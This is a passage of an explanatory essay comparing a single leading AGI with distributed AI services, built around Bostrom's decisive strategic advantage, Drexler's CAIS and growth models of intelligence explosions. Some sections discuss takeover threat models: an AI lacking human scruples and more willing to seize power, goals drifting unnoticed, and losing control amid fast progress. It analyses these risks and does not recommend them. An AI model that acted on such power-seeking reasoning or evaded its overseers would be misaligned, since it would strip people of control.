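# Is a single first-built AGI worth more than many distributed AI systems?

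## What is being compared, and valuable to whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who write about AI strategy disagree over how much it matters who succeeds first and whether anyone else does too. Some argue that the first developer would gain such a large lead that a single system under its control would be worth far more than any collection of rival systems. Others argue that many separate AI services could supply nearly the same value, which leaves little reason to build a single AGI or to fight over control of one.

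Two works from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set the terms of this debate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could end up dictating the future. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), explains that a project far enough ahead of the others would hold a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead sufficient for complete world domination, and might use it to form a "singleton". Bostrom's earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler offered a rival picture, "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), in which general capability comes from many task-focused services, including services that build new services. Later writers still start from one or the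 other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) recasts Bostrom's idea in economic terms, while *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes up Drexler's.

### What counts as AGI, and who supplies it

The definition of AGI above is close to that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes Hassabis and objects that a definition without physical tasks, such as locomotion, isn't really general. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. OpenAI's charter, which Sytsma quotes, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous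 systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

These differences can change the verdict on a given system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It applied five families of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based purely on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced workers. AI has advanced considerably since then, but people still disagree about the word. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's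 AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. Australian specialists also disagreed with Brockman, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

The exact threshold matters less here than the fact that the definitions all describe a range of work. Most refer to "a system" that does this work, but nothing in the list of tasks requires a single system. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rely on this when they contrast a "monolithic" AGI with a "patchwork" AGI, a network of agents that each fall short of general ability but together cover the full range. They call AGI in this second sense a "state of affairs".

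The comparison is between two ways of supplying the same range of capabilities. Central provision means one system supplies them, or one organisation controls the supply. A single system run jointly by a consortium of states would still be central. Distributed provision means many systems under separate control supply them.

### How many agents, how many controllers, and who came first

Arguments about central provision often conflate three questions: whether one agent does the work or many do, whether one organisation has control or several do, and whether a given developer built AGI first. Answering one tells us very little about the others.

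Tomašev and colleagues describe, for a different purpose, a client who wants a financial analysis of a company. One agent plans the job and assigns the pieces. Another searches for news and corporate filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends. The planner then assembles the report. One company could run all four agents in its own data centre, or the client could hire them from four competing firms. The division of labour would be the same either way, and the report might be too, but the power relations would differ, because only in the first case could a single board refuse the client service.

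The reverse also happens when several companies each run a general model that handles the whole job alone. Each model is a unitary agent (one integrated system that pursues goals across many domains), but no single company controls the supply.

| | One organisation in control | Several organisations in control |
|---|---|---|
| One general agent does each job | A single AGI project, as in *Superintelligence* | Rival companies each run their own general model |
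| Many specialised agents share each job | One company runs thousands of specialised agents | Separate firms sell services that customers combine |

The left-hand column is central provision and the right-hand column is distributed provision. The rows make no difference to that.

Drexler writes that organisational centralisation and the architecture of tasks are "distinct considerations, and only loosely coupled". He allows that fast progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between groups and concentrate strong capabilities in a leader, although people sometimes cite his work as a case against central control. His main argument, that services can do whatever a unitary agent could, concerns the rows of the table. It takes further premises to conclude that several organisations will supply those services. Bostrom's worry is mostly about the columns. He says a singleton "need not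 be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions.

Even the distinction between one agent and many can be unclear. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, each car acts separately, but a central process pools what all of them encounter and sends improvements back to the whole fleet. With N cars on the road, the developer gathers experience N times as fast and can spread a range of costs over N vehicles. Tomašev and colleagues add that the agents in a network may all be copies of one base model, so the network can be much less diverse than it looks.

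Grace distinguishes between the people who build an AI, the people who control the project, and the people who direct the finished system. A developer might sell versions of its AI to a wide range of organisations, each of which adapts it to its own ends. Grace notes that all the copies together could outproduce the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because they would not act as a unit. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology. How much control the developer keeps depends on how it supplies the AI. It can cut off customers who rent access, but not users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

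A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from being first, and Sytsma's glossary defines it as an "initial, time-limited lead". A developer that reaches AGI eight months before anyone else is the only supplier for those eight months, but may then be one of five. A latecomer could also end up as the only supplier by overtaking the others or buying them out. A head start matters in the long run only if something happens during it that rivals cannot undo. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is one candidate. Sytsma proposes another, the "decisive economic advantage", in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot catch up.

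### Total value and marginal value

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks that AGI would be enormously valuable. It doesn't follow that central provision would be. The relevant quantity is a difference:

marginal value of central provision = V(central) − V(best distributed alternative)

V stands for the value that each arrangement would produce, and both terms refer to the same moment.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a single AGI would add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and that the best collection of separately controlled services would add $9.7 trillion. The AGI's marginal value, meaning what it would add beyond the services it replaces, is then $0.3 trillion, or 3% of its total. If the services would add only $2 trillion, the marginal value rises to $8 trillion, although nothing about the AGI has changed. If the services are cheaper to run and would add $10.5 trillion,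 the marginal value is negative. The AGI's total value therefore tells us almost nothing about its marginal value unless we also know what the services would add.

That second term should be what others could offer by the time the AGI exists. It is easy to leave it out, and so treat everything an AGI could do as a reason to have a single AGI, or to consider only today's systems. Drexler argues that any technology good enough to build a powerful AGI agent would also be good enough to build a comprehensive set of services, so the alternative improves along with AGI. He therefore concludes that AGI agents would have "relatively low marginal instrumental value".

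Rivals may not have the technology that Drexler's comparison assumes. If one developer makes the breakthrough and keeps it secret, the best available distributed alternative is whatever its rivals can build without it. A rival that knows the method but lacks the chips is similarly limited. Drexler may therefore be right about what the technology permits, while the marginal value of the first AGI is still large for some months or years. Much of the disagreement is about how long that period would last and what the leader could do during it.

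### Value to the owner, to a state and to society

V must also be defined for a particular party. The same arrangement can be worth a great deal to the company that runs it, a different amount to the government of that company's home country, and a different amount again to everyone taken together.

Private value is what the owner can keep, mostly as profit, and it can differ greatly from the value of the work done. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer if the central system does it and $97 if a rival does it, and competition has driven the rival's price close to zero. The owner of the central system can charge about $3, because at any higher price the customer would choose the rival. If the rivals disappear, the owner can charge nearly $100 for the same job. The owner gains about $97, but this money comes from the customer and no new value is created. A company may therefore have strong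 reasons to want to be the only supplier even when society has almost none.

Strategic value is what an arrangement does for a state's power and security relative to other states. The arrangement with the most strategic value may not produce the most wealth. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. In this model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A Prisoner's Dilemma always ends in mutual defection, so this result is not a forecast, but it shows how two governments could each act sensibly from their own point of view and leave both countries poorer.

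Beliefs about first-mover advantage also shape what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants worked out a US government response to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought that AGI gives a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. It is easy to confuse economic and strategic value in such discussions. Sytsma's model tracks only incomes, and a post about Sytsma's report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that the model does not track military or geopolitical power.

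Social value counts the effects on everyone, including people who neither own the system nor live in the leading country. In his note on the singleton, Bostrom says that a good singleton could prevent arms races and solve other coordination problems that a world of independent powers fails to solve. He also says that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, because there is no better-run neighbour to invade, take in emigrants or serve as a model for reform. None of this would appear in a company's accounts. Social value also depends on who "everyone" includes. In a later paper, *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom notes that the long-term verdict on sharing AI research may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to give equal weight to all future generations.

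### Positional value

Much of the gap between these kinds of value comes from whether a capability stays valuable once rivals have it. A good translation of a contract is just as useful to the person who needs to read it if a thousand other systems could have produced it. But a program that spots mispriced shares makes money only while other traders miss them. Once rivals have equally good programs, their trades correct the prices and the profit disappears, even though the program is as capable as before. The trading program has positional value, which depends on being ahead of rivals rather than on the absolute level of capability.

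In military and political uses, much of an AI's value depends on rivals not having the same capability. Bostrom's book lists "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, including hacking. Drexler, citing Bostrom's own text, points out that an AI has these superpowers only if it has an effective monopoly on the capability. A system that can break into any computer today would be far less formidable if defenders had been using systems of the same quality for a year.

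Sytsma's measure of economic dominance is positional by construction. It is the gap between the logarithms of the leader's and the follower's income per person:

Δy = ln(y_leader) − ln(y_follower)

If both incomes double, Δy does not change. Suppose two economies start level, and AGI makes the leader 300 times richer and the follower three times richer. The ratio is now 100 to 1, so Δy has risen from zero to ln 100, or about 4.6. Sytsma uses a hundredfold gap to identify severe cases. By that measure the follower has lost catastrophically, even though its people are three times better off than before. Whether this is a disaster for them depends on what the leader does with its position, and on how much of what they care about is like the translation rather than the trading program.

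## Why might the first developer gain a decisive advantage?

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case that the leading project has a serious chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that it might then make its lead permanent. If Bostrom is right, any distributed alternative would survive only as long as the leader tolerated it.

Bostrom doesn't number the steps of his argument, but there are four:

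1. One project leads the others.
2. The leader's progress speeds up before its rivals catch up, so a lead in time becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The gap in capability gives the leader enough power to dominate everyone else.
4. The leader uses that power to stop its rivals, and forms a singleton.

Some developer will always be ahead, so the only doubt about the first step is the size of the lead. The other three steps could each fail. Bostrom doesn't estimate their probabilities, but if each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be about 51%.

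### How large a lead to expect

Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. He gives the gaps as very approximate.

| Technology | Leader | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
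| Missile carrying several separately targeted warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that a lead in strategically important technology typically lasts a few months to a few years. Leads used to last much longer. China kept a monopoly on silk production for over two thousand years, and executed people who revealed the technique. In the twentieth century, the country behind could often draw on spies and published research, and it knew from the leader's success that the technology was possible.

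Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison to AI than bombs and rockets, which need a great deal of new physical infrastructure. Academics published two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. A government can therefore keep an important idea secret for years. But outsiders found the same ideas on their own, and Britain's head start did not bring it anything close to dominance.

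Copying makes a lead hard to keep. RAND, which published Sytsma's report, describes a standard economic view in which rivals imitate and invest until the early advantage erodes. Bostrom also thinks imitation slows the leader and helps followers, but he adds that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries or have the equipment to use them. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the leader would get that far ahead.

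Bostrom also expects a unified AI to avoid much of the internal friction of human organisations. As a company grows, its managers find it harder to check that employees are serving its interests rather than their own, and a disgruntled employee can take its secrets to a competitor. The parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own, so the system could grow without this problem and leak fewer secrets. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) disputes most of Bostrom's case but accepts this point, and adds that information would also move faster through an AI system than through layers of management.

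There are two problems with relying on this point. Bostrom himself says that the usual frictions would limit a project for as long as humans run it, including while it builds its lead. And every project that reached the same stage would gain the same benefit, including the one in second place. The point therefore helps explain why AI systems might outcompete human organisations much more than why one AI project would outcompete another.

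Factors other than friction also limit the size of organisations. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson says that firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write, but that otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. So even an AI with perfectly loyal parts might do better to buy some services from others.

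### Can the leader pull away in time?

Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on the speed of what Bostrom calls the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For speeds in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

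Bostrom gives an example of a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project starting six months before its nearest rival. For the first nine months of each takeoff, people outside the system do most of the work of improving it. The system then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it does most of that work itself, and it becomes strongly superintelligent three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, when its rival is only halfway through its own takeoff and won't reach the crossover until month 15.

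The result depends on the six-month lead being longer than the final three-month sprint. With a two-month lead, the rival would be ten months into its own takeoff when the leader finished, and already past the crossover. The sprint might also never happen if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, contrary to what many people who expect such a takeoff conclude. He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo judged that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled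 steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at 10 to 100 times the speed. He put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a leading project can pull further ahead of its rivals even if the rest of the world, taken together, innovates faster. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the wider world publishes 100 discoveries a year, while the leader makes 12 and its nearest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. Both can use the published discoveries, so the leader gains 112 a year and the rival gains 110. The leader's advantage over the rival therefore grows by two discoveries a year.

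The first developer's advantage depends on keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up enormously but leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they would still depend on people and their institutions. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project. A project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up the income from selling them, but he pointed out that investors and parent companies had already funded AI companies through years of losses.

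Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the original argument contained a big mistake. He came to think that a takeoff spread across many projects inherently tends to prevent a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader is one year ahead, which he had called a normal gap for technology projects, and then everyone starts to work ten times as fast. The followers now need only about five weeks to make a year's worth of discoveries, so the lead in calendar time shrinks by nine-tenths even if nothing leaks. It therefore isn't safe to assume that today's typical lead would last as long when progress is much faster.

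The post also miscalculates when it equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet Kokotajlo's 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. A gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive lead, as he continues to believe, but the leader would probably have to speed up more than everyone else.

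Hanson thinks the first developer is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. He calls innovation "lumpy" when a few large advances account for much of the progress, so that whoever makes one leaps ahead. Hanson argues that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one initially small system to take over the world, because general ability depends on a great many separate improvements that the rest of the world is also looking for. He compares the fear of a single dominant AI with the prediction by Marx and Engels that one monopolist would take over each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. He says most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become that large.

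In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson put the probability of one AI takeover scenario at "much less than one percent". He says that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve a broad range of abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. An advance with all three features would be rarer still. But his scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically as it grows, without its owners noticing, so his figure doesn't estimate the chance that a leading developer gains a decisive advantage. The three features also aren't independent. A project that automated AI research might make a large and broad advance in a few months, and then it wouldn't need to keep the secret for long.

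The size of the project also matters. In the 2014 discussion of Grace's summary, participants debated the estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would bring its output to only $10 trillion, a modest share of the world total. A project that spends $100 billion would reach the same output with a hundredfold rise. Diego Caleiro objected that a project might need to beat only a small part of the world economy, such as the armies of the major powers, or could steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of an economically dominant firm. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason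 to treat AI as exceptional.

Surprise is less likely now than in 2014, when Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. Ten years later, a US congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### One step ahead may not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether even a very powerful AI would dominate rivals who were close behind. They define AGI more strictly than most, as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They imagine a scale of capability on which the best current AI is at level 1. There may be no level N at which an AI dominates everyone whose AI is at level N − 1, though people who want to race to AGI seem to assume there is. An AI at level 30 might be able to overwhelm rivals at level 15 but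 not a rival at level 29.

Given this objection, the leader could still gain a decisive advantage, but it would have to open a wide gap rather than just cross a threshold first.

Several things could keep the gap between the leader and its followers narrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence of diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model by copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. AI companies in 2025 were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means resisting the most determined efforts of well-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a few months' work could bring them to level 4 or 5. A state that stole the weights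 could almost erase the leader's advantage overnight if it had the skill to use and improve the model.

But a stolen model doesn't include the leader's later improvements. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that ordinary spying and leaking happen at human speed. If the leader's AI is improving itself rapidly, the copy may be several levels out of date by the time the thief has it working. The commenter also expects a project deep into an intelligence explosion to become much harder to attack. Theft therefore protects followers best when progress is slow and they are already least likely to fall far behind.

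Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even an intelligence explosion might not give the first developer a decisive advantage, because the developer would need to keep control of its AI, and very fast, hurried progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government to doubt that it would benefit from winning the race, but not to expect power to stay dispersed, because the AI itself might become dominant.

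They then consider two countries that must each decide whether to race. On the view they oppose, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and being left behind 0. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, though, racing is still never the worse choice, since it does just as well as restraint against a restrained opponent (3 either way) and better against one that races (1 instead of 0). So doubts about decisive advantage do not by themselves settle whether to race, and much depends on the paper's other proposals for changing what the opponent does through cooperation and deterrence.

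### Turning capability into power

Even if the leader opens up a wide gap, it still has to turn an extremely capable AI in a data centre into power over other people. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission. Scientists discovered it in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Rivals can use such a delay to respond. Their task is also easier, because acquiring enough power to resist the leader usually takes less time than acquiring enough to dominate.

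In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale lists questions to ask about any proposed route from AI to dominance: whether it uses technology that people already consider plausible or needs a fundamental breakthrough, who could use it, what materials they would need, and what others could do to counter it. The most revealing question is how long the leader would have to keep control of the AI, because that time can be compared with the length of the lead.

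By that test, the economic and political routes look slow. A company could try to earn enough from its AI to buy up the supply of chips and hire away its rivals' best researchers. But earning that much would take time, because rivals with products almost as good would be competing for the same customers. A company that sought political power to restrict its competitors would have to wait for elections, which are usually years apart, or for a legislature to act. A lead of eight months would probably run out first. A country has more time and resources than a company, and could perhaps outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines this possibility.

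Military power takes time to build as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that AI advances will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which somebody has to manufacture. If rivals have nuclear weapons, the leader would also need either a way to neutralise them or a reason to believe that nobody would use them.

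Digital attacks could be much faster. An AI that can break into a rival's computers might disrupt the rival's research within days, without its developer having to build factories or win elections. Whether this would work depends on the balance between offence and defence. The attacker can choose when to strike and may need only one way in. The defenders know their own systems and can use their own AI, perhaps only one step behind, to find and repair weaknesses first. They can also keep copies of their work offline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the balance as unknown, and the argument that a developer with a lead of only a few months could quickly take over depends heavily on it.

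People who think a small group can turn a technological lead into conquest often cite the Spanish in the Americas. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader pointed out that a few hundred men under Cortés, and then a few hundred under Pizarro, defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish carried diseases to which they were immune, took the opposing leaders hostage and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance as the strategic adviser to one side in a war. That is a fair reply, but the Spanish faced opponents with no firearms, so their case resembles a large technological lead more than a narrow one.

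Weaker rivals can also combine. If the leader has 30% of the world's AI capability and three others have 25%, 25% and 20%, it is stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would struggle to share research, because AI progress depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. But the rivals could still help one another without sharing research, by refusing to sell the leader chips or by threatening to retaliate together. For reasons like these, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" as one possible result of someone building AGI.

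### Would the leader use its power?

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then and for some time afterwards. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it, and he refused. The American monopoly ended without the formation of a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the global level.

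*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a country with a temporary monopoly is tempted to use it before it disappears. The post argues that superintelligence would create the same temptation, and that whoever is in the lead might be able to act on it without bloodshed.

Bostrom gives several reasons why human leaders hold back from seizing power. Few people would stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. Many refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and most are unsure how an unprecedented seizure of power would turn out. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 take power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so all of them have some reason to leave the existing rules alone.

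An AI acting as a single agent might have none of these inhibitions. Better technology would also make a takeover easier and less harmful. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anybody. He concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely than past human powers to use its advantage. Most of his reasons, however, apply to an AI that makes its own decisions. If a company's board or a government still gives the orders, the people in charge have the same fears and scruples as before, even though a takeover would be easier and less harmful. Wu adds that even an AI with a use for power might not choose world domination, because it could have several conflicting goals.

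The leader might also use its power in a limited way. Kokotajlo had in mind a project that chooses not to take over the world but helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would still end the competition.

### Does one organisation have to be in control?

The group that gains a decisive advantage can be much larger than the single company with one AI that people usually picture. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It answered to the US government, which answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. He expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to takeoff.

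A national industry could also hold the lead. Suppose that five companies in one country make 12, 10, 9, 8 and 7 secret discoveries a year, all different. If the government could make them share, each would have 46 a year, a much larger advantage over foreign competitors than the best company could have gained alone. The companies could still compete for customers at home. However, secrecy would be harder to keep, because each discovery could leak from any of the five companies.

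An alliance of countries could do the same, if its members trusted one another. The United States worked with Britain and Canada on the atomic bomb but hid the project from the Soviet Union, which was then also its ally. Kokotajlo treats a successful coalition as just another project. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to, which suggests that a national lead depends on deliberate effort as well as good companies.

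Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but he says it could happen without a technological lead. Support for a world government might build up after a catastrophe, or a moral code that rewards people for following it might spread until everyone does.

In Bostrom's argument about AI, the winners must be able to act together against their rivals at the decisive moment, as five companies might if a government could direct them. If a national industry or an alliance could gain the same advantage, the only benefits of replacing it with a single AGI project would be tighter secrecy and faster decisions, and rivals would then have a single project to steal from or sabotage.

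## Does a small lead grow, or only persist?

Bostrom's argument works only if a lead of a few months turns into a large gap in capability. For that to happen, the leader must improve faster than its rivals, which are improving too. Many people expect the gap to widen once AI does most AI research, because the leader's AI would help to build better AI, which would do the next round of research faster. A follower could run the same loop but would start later. Whether the gap then grows, stays the same or closes depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one.

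### If both developers grow exponentially

Let A be a developer's capability, measured by how much AI research its systems can do in a month. If A doubles every T months, then after t months

A(t) = A(0) × 2^(t/T)

Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path, L months behind. Its capability now is what the leader's was L months ago, so the ratio between them is

A(t) ÷ A(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

The ratio does not depend on the date t, so it stays constant. With a three-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader is always 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is always 2^3, or 8, times as capable. A three-month lead is a larger advantage when growth is faster, but in both cases it persists without growing.

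In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of another has about 1.8 times as much effective compute. The gap in ability between their models may be smaller, because each further gain might need exponentially more effective compute.

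Suppose growth speeds up from one doubling every six months to one a month. If both developers speed up at the same time, perhaps by buying the same research tool, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the follower needs only two weeks to cover the gap. This is why Kokotajlo came to think that faster progress everywhere would shrink a lead. But if each developer speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough, the leader gets three months of fast growth before the follower begins. The ratio then climbs from 1.4 to 8 and stays there. A developer can therefore widen its lead by keeping its best research model private, since selling it would give rivals some of the same speed-up.

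### If growth keeps speeding up

The picture changes if better AI raises the growth rate itself. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which capability grows, k is a constant, and e is the strength of the feedback. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the solution is

A(t) = [ek(S − t)]^(−1/e)

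S is the date on which A would become infinite. The follower's curve has the same shape but reaches its limit L months later, at S + L. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

ratio = (1 + L/(S − t))^(1/e)

As the leader approaches S, the ratio of its capability to the follower's grows without bound. With a three-month lead and an e of 0.5, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as the follower a year before S, 4 times as capable three months before, and 16 times as capable one month before. The follower is still three months behind, but that gap now represents far more progress because growth has sped up.

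No real quantity can become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that point. Signals take time to cross a chip, for example, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. Nobody knows when the curve will bend, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. If both developers face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the ratio between them falls back to 1. So even explosive growth may produce an enormous lead that lasts only a few months, unless the leader uses that time to do something its rivals can't undo.

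### Returns to research effort

Whether e is above zero depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study a world in which AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so further progress must come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They define the returns to research, r, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

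In their toy example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, the doublings come ever faster until the model reaches its limit after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Growth accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, which happens when r is above 1.

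If software grows as total research to the power r, and the AIs do research in proportion to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2 − 1/r), so e in the equation above is 1 − 1/r. The table applies this to a follower that automates its research three months after the leader. As in Eth and Davidson's illustration, the first doubling after automation takes a month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Leader's advantage when the follower automates | Afterwards |
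|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 5 times | Falls to 1.7 times by month 12 |
| 1 | The same | 8 times | Stays at 8 times |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | About 15 times | Grows without bound before month 6 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Leader has already reached the model's limit | The model no longer applies |

With an r of 3, the leader reaches that point in 2.7 months, before the follower has begun. With an r of 0.7, the follower steadily closes the gap, even though software still improves about thirtyfold in the leader's first year.

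Eth and Davidson estimated r from past research done by people. The research group Epoch AI estimated a median of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for improvements not included in these figures, such as new abilities and better use of a model after training. Their best guess was roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

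That range favours acceleration, but not by much. The image recognition estimate extends below 1 and uses the number of published authors as a measure of research effort, and the upward adjustments are largely judgement. Returns must also fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Ten researchers working for a month also usually achieve less than one working for ten months. In the model, this crowding brings both explosions and fizzles closer to exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a more detailed model that includes crowding, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit.

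### Chips, experiments and training time

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers who share a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same chips gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. If this relationship holds throughout an explosion, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for growth to accelerate, and the median estimate for image recognition is lower than that.

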